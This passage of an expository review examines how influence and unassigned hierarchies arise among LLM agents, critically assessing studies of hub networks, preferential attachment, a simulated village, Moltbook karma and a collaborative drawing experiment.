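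A hub can also persuade the others if it speaks first. In Han and colleagues' star network, agents sent reports only to the hub, but the same formula can be applied in the other direction. With α = 0.5, a hub that first reads all six reports gets s = 1.5/2.25 = 0.67 and corrects its mistake. If it announces its answer before reading them, each of the five correct agents compares its own judgment with the hub's alone, gets 0.3/(0.3 + 0.45) = 0.4, and switches to the wrong answer. Together the five could have outweighed the hub, but in a star network they don't see one another's answers.

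Star networks were most accurate at α = 0.75 among the values tested. At that value, GPT-4o hubs judged 82% of claims correctly, compared with 70% for GPT-4o working alone and 85% for a network in which all seven agents could communicate with one another over several rounds. A central hub therefore reduced accuracy only slightly on average, even though it could override a correct majority.

Han and colleagues mixed models to test how much the hub's own ability mattered. When one branch of the network ran on GPT-4o and the other on GPT-3.5, a GPT-4o hub was right in 82% of cases and a GPT-3.5 hub in 77%. The two versions of Llama showed a similar gap of four points. The direction of these gaps fits the formula, but they could be due to chance, since the researchers report only that their standard errors are below 9 percentage points.

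Hubs also agreed more often with the branch that ran on their own model. In one case, the hub agreed with 87% of the agents in that branch and 74% in the other. Han and colleagues infer that hubs are more receptive to reasoning that resembles their own. But copies of one model would often agree even if they never communicated, so the higher agreement is not yet evidence that the hub listened to one branch more than the other.

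The formula also understates the effect of the other agents. The hub reads their reports before giving its own judgment and confidence, and the program then counts those reports again. Even at α = 1, which Han and colleagues call fully independent, the reports may already have changed the hub's judgment.

A larger group can correct its hub because the formula adds up the neighbors' weights instead of averaging them, so the hub's share of the total weight can be well below α = 0.75. In the example with six other agents, its share is 0.675/1.575 = 43%, and with 24 others as confident as those six it would be only 16%. If the program averaged the neighbors' weights, the hub in the example would keep 82% in a group of any size, and the other agents could not overrule it even if they all agreed.

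## Rank and influence that nobody assigned

Agents that start with the same powers can also form an emergent hierarchy, meaning unequal influence that persists and that nobody assigned. Researchers often look for one by counting who receives the most messages, votes or followers, but unequal counts are not enough, because chance alone can produce them. If 100 comments land at random on the posts of 100 agents, the ten agents with the most comments will get about 30 of them, and 37 agents will get none. If another 100 comments land at random, the top ten will probably be different.

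An agent that always gets the most comments may still have no influence, because the others may comment on its posts and then do what they would have done anyway. A researcher therefore has to show that the same agents keep ranking highest, that they change what others do, and that neither the prompts nor the program gave them their rank.

### How a lucky start can last

In preferential attachment, agents that already have many connections gain new connections faster. Suppose A and B are equally capable and have one connection each. Newcomers arrive one at a time and connect to A or B with a probability equal to that agent's share of the existing connections. The first newcomer is equally likely to choose either. If it chooses A, A has two of the three connections, so the second newcomer chooses A with a probability of 67%. If the second also chooses A, the probability that the third does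 rises to 75%.

B can still catch up, but the agent that wins the first newcomer has a 75% chance of being ahead in the long run. Across all runs, A's share after many newcomers is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, so in half of them one agent ends up with at least three quarters of the connections. If newcomers ignored existing connections, both shares would settle near 50%.

A researcher can check for this kind of luck by restarting the same group many times. If a different agent leads each time, early luck probably decided the ranking, but if the same agent always leads, the cause is more likely its model, prompt or name.

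### Networks that LLM agents build

In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026), LLM agents decided how much to communicate with one another while they answered questions from partial evidence or debated. Each network had two types of agent, R and B, which differed in model or role. It started with two agents of each type and grew for 100 steps.

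At each step, a program either added an agent or chose existing agents to interact. It then picked several possible pairs, each with a source and a target. The source wrote a message to persuade the target to connect, and the target decided how many tokens, how many extra rounds of conversation and how much reasoning to give the connection. The program rescaled these amounts so that every step added the same total.

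The agents did not choose whom to consider. The program picked the type of target with the probability

Pr(R) = (D_R + N_R δ) / (D + N δ)

where D_R is the communication that type R has received so far and D is the total for both types. N_R and N are the corresponding numbers of agents, and δ is a constant that gives a type with little communication some chance of selection. Suppose there are ten agents of each type, R has received 60 of 90 units, and δ is 1. The program then picks R 64% of the time. It used the same kind of rule for sources, based on how much each type had sent.

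Part of the preferential attachment is therefore built into the program, although Zhang and Krishnamurthy describe the networks as forming autonomously. The rescaling strengthens it, because if every target in a step happens to be of type R, R receives that step's whole total, even if the agents consider all the connections nearly worthless. But the program picks at random within a type, so a popular agent has no advantage over an unpopular one of the same type. Making δ very large would remove the advantage of past communication and show how much inequality the agents' own decisions produce.

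Zhang and Krishnamurthy measured influence as the communication an agent sends divided by what it receives. In pairs of models from the same family, the stronger model typically had the higher ratio. They compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Llama 3.3 70B with Llama 3.1 8B. The gap varied with the task and the pair of models.

An agent's role could reverse this pattern. When all the agents ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, Explainers generally had higher ratios than Verifiers, and the same was true of Proponents over Opponents and Comprehensive Analysts over Selective Analysts. These higher-ratio roles kept their advantage even when they ran on the weaker Gemini model and the other roles ran on the stronger one. Zhang and Krishnamurthy call this a glass ceiling, meaning that capable agents cannot reach central positions.

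That term may be too strong, because an Explainer's job is to send information and a Verifier's is to receive and check it. A Verifier that reads everything and stops the group from accepting a wrong answer could be very influential and still have a low ratio. The ratio also ignores volume, so an agent that sends 2 units and receives 1 scores higher than one that sends 90 and receives 60.

In the accompanying theorem, θ is type R's share of all communication, and F(θ) is the share that R can expect of the next step. R's share stops changing, on average, when F(θ) = θ. Under pure preferential attachment, F(θ) = θ for every share, so an early lead can last. But if F(θ) were 0.2 + 0.7θ, for example, a share of 40% would tend to rise, a share of 90% would tend to fall, and both would eventually reach about 67%. Zhang and Krishnamurthy assume that only one such stable share exists. If they are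 right, a type's early luck eventually stops mattering, and lasting gaps come from how the program and the agents treat each type.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy also froze some finished networks and let the agents exchange information for five rounds. Correct answers spread when the central agents were reliable, and false claims spread when they were unreliable. In a further test, reducing communication from the favored role to the other one made answers modestly more accurate when the favored role was less reliable and less accurate when it was more reliable. All the agents in these tests ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the results concern the reliability of roles and do not show what happens when a stronger or weaker model is at the center.

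### Does proposing bring authority?

Agents can also gain influence by suggesting what others should do. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a village of 18 agents for 30 rounds, mainly with DeepSeek-V3. Two families had six members each, and the other six agents had no relatives. The simulation tested the Chinese sociologist Fei Xiaotong's idea that obligations in rural society weaken with distance from one's own family.

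Each round, the agents sorted into communities according to how close they felt to one another. They made speeches and proposed how to divide the work of producing three goods. An agent could propose plans for itself and for up to three others at a time. Each agent then chose its own work, without having to follow any proposal, and the community pooled and shared the goods.

Ji and colleagues defined an agent's "decision authority" as how closely other agents' final choices matched the plans it had proposed to them. By the definitions used here, this is an attempt to measure influence, since no agent had a formal right to decide. Family membership, social identity, accumulated gains and the round together explained about 10% of the variance in decision authority. Adding the number of other agents an agent made proposals to raised this to about 69%. The result was nearly the same whether all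 the agents had equal skills or each group specialized in one good. The complexity of an agent's speeches added almost nothing to the variance explained.

Part of this increase follows from the definition, because an agent that makes no proposals to others has an authority of 0. Even if proposals had no real effect and each proposer's authority were a random number between 0 and 1, whether an agent made a proposal would explain 60% of the variance in authority if half of the agents made one proposal each and the other half made none. If the proposers made one, two or three proposals equally often, the number of proposals would explain 45%.

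The proportion in the village depends on how often agents proposed nothing to anyone, and one comparison suggests that this matters a lot. Ji and colleagues removed the parts of the agents' reasoning about emotion, ethics and social identity. The share of proposals that DeepSeek agents made to others fell from 44% to 14%, and average authority fell from 0.186 to 0.056, both drops of about 70%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, however, that share fell only from 66% to 62%, while authority fell by 39%. The score must therefore reflect more than whether agents make proposals. The paper gives exactly the same figures for GPT-4o mini as for DeepSeek, which may be a copying error, so they don't reliably confirm the DeepSeek result.

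A match between a proposal and a choice is also weak evidence that the proposal affected the choice. When one family is best at producing a certain good, an agent's suggestion that they produce it will usually match their choice, even if they never read it. An agent can therefore score as well by predicting choices as by influencing them. The formula also seems to contain a misprint, since a perfect match would give an infinite score instead of the stated maximum of 1.

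Ji and colleagues say in the main text that proposals drive authority, but they warn in an appendix that the rise in R² does not identify a cause. The existing logs would allow a better test. Agents stated plans for their own work before making their final choices, so a researcher could measure whether proposals moved recipients away from their own plans. A new experiment could randomly withhold some proposals and compare the choices of agents that did and did not receive them.

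It is also unclear whether the same agents stay at the top of this hierarchy. Ji and colleagues found that authority stayed unequally distributed throughout the 30 rounds, but the agents with the most authority could have changed from round to round. Comparing each agent's authority in the first ten rounds with its authority in the last ten would show whether the ranking lasted.

### Attention and karma on Moltbook

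Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents, launched on January 28, 2026. Agents post, comment and vote, and their accounts have followers and a reputation score called karma. Moltbook provides evidence from a large population outside the laboratory, but researchers have much less control than in an experiment.

Attention on Moltbook was unequal from the start. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) studied 15,083 accounts active in the first twelve days. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every account has the same amount and approaches 1 when one account has everything. The coefficient was 0.601 for posts and 0.992 for upvotes. Posts were spread across more accounts, while a few accounts received nearly all the upvotes.

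In *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, Hou and Ji (2026) counted 161,320 links among 17,417 accounts, each from a commenter to the account it answered. The top 10% of accounts received nearly half of the links. Chance cannot explain this much inequality, since random links would have given those accounts about 16%.

Accounts that joined early had more upvotes. This would fit preferential attachment, but early accounts also had more time to collect upvotes, and Price and colleagues' comparison does not correct for this. Most accounts were not active long enough to hold a lasting rank, with a median of 2.48 minutes.

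In *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) argue that karma is a robust sign of trust. In a sample of 3,050 posts and 5,839 comments, an agent's follower count correlated more strongly with its karma (0.43) than with its number of posts (0.25). They infer that agents prefer to follow others with a good record and pay less attention to those that merely post a lot.

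These correlations are modest. Karma accounts for 18% of the variance in follower counts, and the number of posts for 6%. An agent whose posts appear near the top of the feed may gain both karma and followers without anyone checking its record. Trust would also require agents to rely on high-karma accounts, for example by accepting their claims more readily, which follower counts do not measure.

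A much larger study, *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), found almost no connection between an agent's karma and its followers or activity. Across 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments collected over 40 days, karma had a correlation of 0.001 with followers and 0.050 with total activity. The account with the most karma had 235,000 points but only four posts. No post on the platform had more than 7,858 upvotes, so those four could have earned at most about 31,000 points. Comments could account for the rest only if this account had received about a quarter of all upvotes ever given to comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the account's karma came from outside the voting system, although posts missing from their data could also explain it.

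A few such accounts could also explain why the two studies disagree. The usual correlation coefficient is very sensitive to extreme values, so accounts with enormous karma and few followers could hide a connection between the two among ordinary accounts. Correlating ranks instead of raw values in both data sets would reduce this problem. The larger study is a good reason to doubt that karma signals trust across the platform, but it does not rule out a connection within the smaller sample.

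Karma has some connection with behavior on Moltbook, so Zerhoudi and colleagues go too far if they mean that it has none. Among accounts with more than 1,000 karma, 95.8% of posts drew a response, whereas 40.4% of all posts received a comment. These figures do not show that agents read the scores and trusted high-karma authors. Moltbook's feeds rank posts by score, and half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds, so agents may have responded to what they saw first.

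The platform's instructions also explain some of the behavior. Many agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that by default fetched a checklist from Moltbook every 30 minutes and followed it. The checklist covered commenting but not upvoting, and agents largely ignored separate advice to upvote good posts until the platform made upvoting an explicit step. A shortage of votes may therefore reflect a missing instruction more than what agents thought of the posts.

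People also choose the models behind the accounts, write the prompts and can tell agents what to post. Price and colleagues note press reports of weak checks on whether a person or an agent was operating an account. They also found 14 closely linked accounts that all promoted the same cryptocurrency. If one person ran them, the combined attention they received would be evidence of that person's influence. Hou and Ji describe Moltbook as a mixed system of people and AI.

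Moltbook's operator could separate some of these causes by giving randomly chosen agents a feed in random order, with no karma scores. If their attention still concentrated on the same accounts, the ranking could not be the only cause. Showing other agents false karma scores would test whether they use karma to decide whom to trust.

### When agents can see the ranking

A visible ranking can create the inequality it seems to measure. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite an experiment on a platform with human users, in which one randomly added upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (Auber, 2026) explored a similar process among LLM agents, using a shared drawing with no set goal. In the first runs, each of 25 agents controlled a 20-by-20-pixel square and could see the whole picture. Auber calls the approach "anoptical" because it looks for hidden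 structures that organize a network much as a vanishing point organizes a painting.

The experiments had four phases:

| Phase | What agents had to do | Predictions and visible ranking | Imitation | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draw without constraints | No | None | Separate, unrelated drawings |
| 2 | Keep descriptions of the picture short | No | Conditional | Convergence and the first inequality |
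| 3 | Seek the unexpected | No | Strategic | A coherent picture |
| 4 | Seek the unexpected and predict the picture accurately | Yes | Preferential | An early hierarchy |

In the last phase, agents could see how accurately the others predicted the picture, and the best predictors attracted the most attention. Auber says the ranking made an existing hierarchy visible and self-reinforcing. But this phase introduced prediction, the ranking and preferential imitation together. If the rules encouraged agents to copy the best predictors, the hierarchy was partly built in. Even without such a rule, agents can learn from a published list of the best predictors which quality to value and who has most of it.

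The ranking cannot explain the first inequality, which appeared in phase 2. Agents with limited descriptions had a reason to copy simple shapes, and some agents attracted more attention than others. This early inequality is the better evidence of an unassigned hierarchy, but Auber calls the experiments preliminary. Some agent will always be the most copied, so the evidence would be stronger if the same agents stayed ahead for the rest of the session.

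The results are too limited to support Auber's suggestion that inequality of this kind is unavoidable in interacting systems that make predictions. Phase 1 produced no hierarchy, and the inequality in phase 2 appeared before agents had to predict anything.

Players in this game can attract attention without skill or effort. In a session with human participants at the Centre Pompidou in Paris, one left his square black and did nothing more, and the others soon rearranged their drawings around it. He would have had no authority by a measure based on proposals, like the one used in Ji and colleagues' village.

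An experimenter could isolate the effect of the ranking by keeping the rules of phase 4 and showing some groups the true ranking, some a random one and some none. If agents copied whoever was at the top of the random list, the list would be creating the hierarchy. If agents copied the best predictors even without seeing a ranking, they would have found them by watching the picture.
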